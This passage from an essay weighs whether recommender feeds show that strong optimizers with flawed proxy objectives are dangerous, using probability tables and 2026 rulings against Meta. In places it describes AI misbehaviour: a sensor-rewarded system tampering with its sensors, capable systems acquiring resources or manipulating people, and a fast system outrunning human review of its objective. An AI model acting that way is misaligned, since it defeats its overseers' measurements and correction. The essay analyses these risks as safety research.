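Grace also doubts that learned objectives will leave out anything important enough for the theorem to apply. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs rarely do. Staff choose which actions a value formula includes and what each is worth, so they may leave something out, as the child does. If Grace is right, feeds may even make future systems that learn their objectives from many examples of human judgment seem more dangerous than they are.

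A published reply to her essay disputes most of this. It defines a system as goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, regardless of how it works inside. On this definition, the danger depends on how hard the objective is. Driving a car across town requires no new methods, but a system that achieves something all of humanity currently can't must find methods nobody has used. Many of those would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. On this view, customers will keep asking for harder things until weak pseudo-agents are no longer enough.

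The reply also distinguishes between two kinds of small error. If the proxy $U'$ never differs from the true value $U$ by more than $\varepsilon$, even a perfect optimizer does little harm. Let $\hat s$ be the best state according to the proxy and $s^*$ the truly best one. Then

$$U(\hat s)\ge U'(\hat s)-\varepsilon\ge U'(s^*)-\varepsilon\ge U(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

An objective is dangerous when it is right in familiar situations but badly wrong in others. For example, a system rewarded for what its sensors show might tamper with the sensors. Image generators don't remove this danger, because they produce typical faces rather than the image that a face detector would score highest. When researchers search for that image, the result isn't a face.

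The disagreement makes feeds hard to use as evidence about strong optimization. Raising weekly retention by a few hundredths of a percent is an easy objective by the reply's standard, and a company can do it by reordering videos. If feeds are safe because their task is easy, their safety isn't evidence that systems with hard tasks are safe.

### Feeds as too weak to count

People who consider feeds irrelevant to strong optimization can accept both the theorem and the history of social media. A ranking stack has a narrow range of actions and usually looks only one response ahead, so it doesn't meet the conditions for catastrophe set by Marklund and colleagues. They point out that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign, which fits their theory because an inept system can't cause the kind of catastrophe they describe. We should therefore expect weak feeds with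 flawed objectives to avoid catastrophe whether or not strong optimizers are dangerous.

The company is harder to classify because it does select changes for their results and can redesign the whole product. But its experiments are slow and noisy, and outsiders can force it to change course.

### How much the absence of disaster proves

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of feeds. Let $q$ be the probability that they are strong optimizers. Suppose a strong optimizer with a flawed objective leads to disaster with a chance of 0.9 if the general claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, while a weak one never does. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the absence of disaster is in each case:

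$$\frac{P(\text{no disaster}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{no disaster}\mid\text{claim false})}=\frac{1-0.9q}{1-0.1q}$$

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for or against the claim, and a ratio near zero would be strong evidence against it. The last column gives the conclusion for someone who initially gave the claim a 50% chance.

| Probability that feeds are strong optimizers | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards |
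|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 10% |

The absence of disaster is almost no evidence at 0.05, but at 0.8 it should more than halve someone's belief. Two people can therefore agree on everything that has happened since 2012 and draw very different conclusions, because one is thinking of the ranking stack and the other of the company with its thousands of engineers.

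The calculation assumes that a disaster would already have happened and that we would recognize it. If the chance of both were only one in five, the ratio at $q=0.8$ would rise from 0.30 to 0.87. Slow damage might take decades to appear, in which case the lack of a recognized disaster so far would provide little reassurance, even if feeds were strong optimizers.

The lack of a disaster is also evidence about the feeds themselves. Someone who is certain that the claim is true and starts out 80% confident that feeds are strong optimizers should lower that confidence to 29% after seeing no disaster. This is reasonable, but the same person can then no longer describe feeds as some of the most powerful optimizers in the world.

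Counting more platforms doesn't help much. If Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X were independent cases, each with a 0.05 chance of being strong, the combined ratio would be 0.81. But they have similar designs, so they are probably all weak or all strong. If so, the ratio for all five is 0.97, no better than the ratio for one.

### Whether there has been no disaster

The reassuring reading also holds only if its premise is true. People most often blame feeds for polarization, misinformation and damage to young people's mental health. Experiments have found small effects on polarization at most, although they can't rule out larger effects when everyone's feed changes. In Facebook's own data, some of the feed's weights were linked to misinformation. The claims about mental health have gone furthest in court.

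A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million, the first U.S. verdict in a social media addiction case (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*), and both companies have appealed.

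In August 2026, a New Mexico judge went further, ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance and had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations among the features he blamed. The $567 million was on top of a $375 million penalty from a jury in March. Meta told Fox Business that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

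Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. The comparison fits the theorem's idea of an omitted attribute, because a factory's owner can leave pollution out of the accounts. But a factory can pollute without being a strong optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show that the platforms are strong optimizers.

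Most of the other prominent cases have ended in settlements. A federal judge has approved Meta's agreement with US states, reportedly worth between $17 billion and $18 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In the weeks before a second Los Angeles trial over two teenagers' claims, TikTok and YouTube settled, then Meta, then Snap. Bansal quotes lawyers who note that companies can settle without admitting liability or setting a precedent, and that it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific person. The two Los Angeles trials were supposed to be test cases for more than 3,000 others. Each settlement removes a verdict from that sample, so the few that remain may not be typical of what juries would decide.

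These rulings make it hard to say that feeds have done no serious harm. They are weaker evidence about ranking, because they concern the whole design, including features that people at the companies chose, such as autoplay and notifications, and don't show how much the recommendations contributed. The harms also fall short of the disaster in the theorem. Parents, courts and companies can still change the products, and nobody has shown that people in general are far worse off than they would be without feeds.

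### The same discount for harm

The same discount for weak optimization applies whether we treat these harms as a warning or the survival of civilization as reassurance. To calculate how strongly finding serious harm would support the general claim, suppose any feed, weak or strong, has a 50% chance of causing such harm through its scale alone. A strong feed also has the additional chance of disaster used earlier, which is 90% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false.

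| Probability that feeds are strong optimizers | Ratio if no disaster has occurred | Ratio if serious harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.59 |

With $q$ at 0.05, proof that feeds had caused serious harm would do little to support the claim that strong optimizers are dangerous, because weak systems could also have caused that harm. The absence of disaster counts against the claim about as little. Anyone who considers feeds too weak to be reassuring therefore cannot consistently cite them as proof that strong optimizers are dangerous.

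People can easily avoid this conclusion by changing what they mean by "the algorithm". They may include the company, its notifications and the creators who write for the feed when discussing harm, but mean only a neural network that predicts likes when someone points out that civilization has survived. They can just as easily make the opposite switch, for example by praising the power of the company's experiments and then blaming every harm on human nature. To argue fairly, they have to mean the same system when they discuss both the harms and the lack of disaster.

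A person who worries about AI might answer that if even weak optimizers do harm, strong ones must do more. This reasonable argument assumes that harm grows with strength, but a more capable recommender might also be better at finding what people would be glad to have seen. Feeds can help test that assumption, but not the final claim about disaster.

### Whether the gap grows with pressure

According to the theorem, the proxy and the true value move apart as optimization continues. Some divergence is almost inevitable and needn't be bad, since posts can keep improving on average while their scores rise faster than their value. An eventual fall in the true value matters more, and the table for the four-attribute feed shows one.

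Most of the experiments described earlier compare only two settings, such as ranking on and ranking off. On Twitter, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less. This is consistent with satisfaction rising and then falling as optimization gets stronger, with ranking past the peak for politics but not for other subjects. However, comparing two settings can't show where satisfaction starts to fall.

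A platform could measure the curve by varying how strictly it follows the scores. For example, it could fill each place in the feed by drawing post $i$ with a probability of

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the post's score and $\beta$ is the pressure. At $\beta=0$, every candidate is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the feed approaches ordinary sorting. The company would assign different values of $\beta$ to random groups for six months or more, then compare engagement with retention, well-being and whether people were glad to have seen the posts.

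If engagement kept rising while the other measures peaked and fell, that would be evidence from feeds for the mechanism behind the general claim. If everything kept rising, the proxy would be adequate over the range that feeds can reach. Neither result would show what happens beyond that range. In the four-attribute example, someone who watched the proxy rise only from 2 to 10 would see steady improvement and miss the decline that begins immediately afterwards.

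### Whether institutions notice and correct it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more hopeful result for designers who keep updating the proxy. At each update, the designers should include the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the feed example, these are revenue and engagement at first, because both are scarce, and diversity and well-being after the balanced point. If the robot doesn't waste resources, each proxy improves outcomes for a while, and the designers have to replace it before the improvement stops.

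This works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond. Suppose revenue and engagement in the example each rise by one point a year. The feed reaches its best state after four years, and all the gains have vanished after six. Designers who review the proxy every three years would see the value still rising at the first review, leave the proxy alone, and find the gains gone at the second. A system ten times as fast would reach the proxy's maximum, with diversity and well-being at zero, in about seven months, more than two years before the first review.

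Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding anger. The states' lawsuit against Meta, which followed years of complaints, also took about three years, from 2023 to the settlement in 2026. Such delays were harmful but survivable with feeds. They would be far more dangerous with a system that could do most of its damage in a few months.

The legal remedies show how hard it is to correct the objective itself. *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the New Mexico judge refused the state's request to redesign Meta's recommendation algorithms. The settlement with the states mostly limits how and when teenagers use the product. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) reports that users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block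 from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Teenagers can also choose an unpersonalized feed, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. That condition reflects a problem for any company that corrects a profitable system, since its users may move to a rival that hasn't made the same change.

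Here, unlike with disaster and harm, good and bad results shouldn't count equally as evidence, because feeds are about the easiest case for correction. Staff can edit the weights in minutes, the ranking stack doesn't resist, and millions of people can see the results. If institutions often respond too slowly under these conditions, they will probably struggle with systems that are faster, harder to understand or able to resist changes. Success with feeds is much weaker evidence that institutions would manage those systems. The main reason to discount the slow response is that the danger was disputed and gradual, and people might act faster against an obvious threat.

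Vendrov and Nixon see a risk even if efforts to improve recommenders succeed. If companies made recommenders that people found transparent, helpful and reliable, the public might come to trust AI systems in general and give them more control. The methods that worked on recommenders could then fail on more capable systems, after people had stopped looking for problems.
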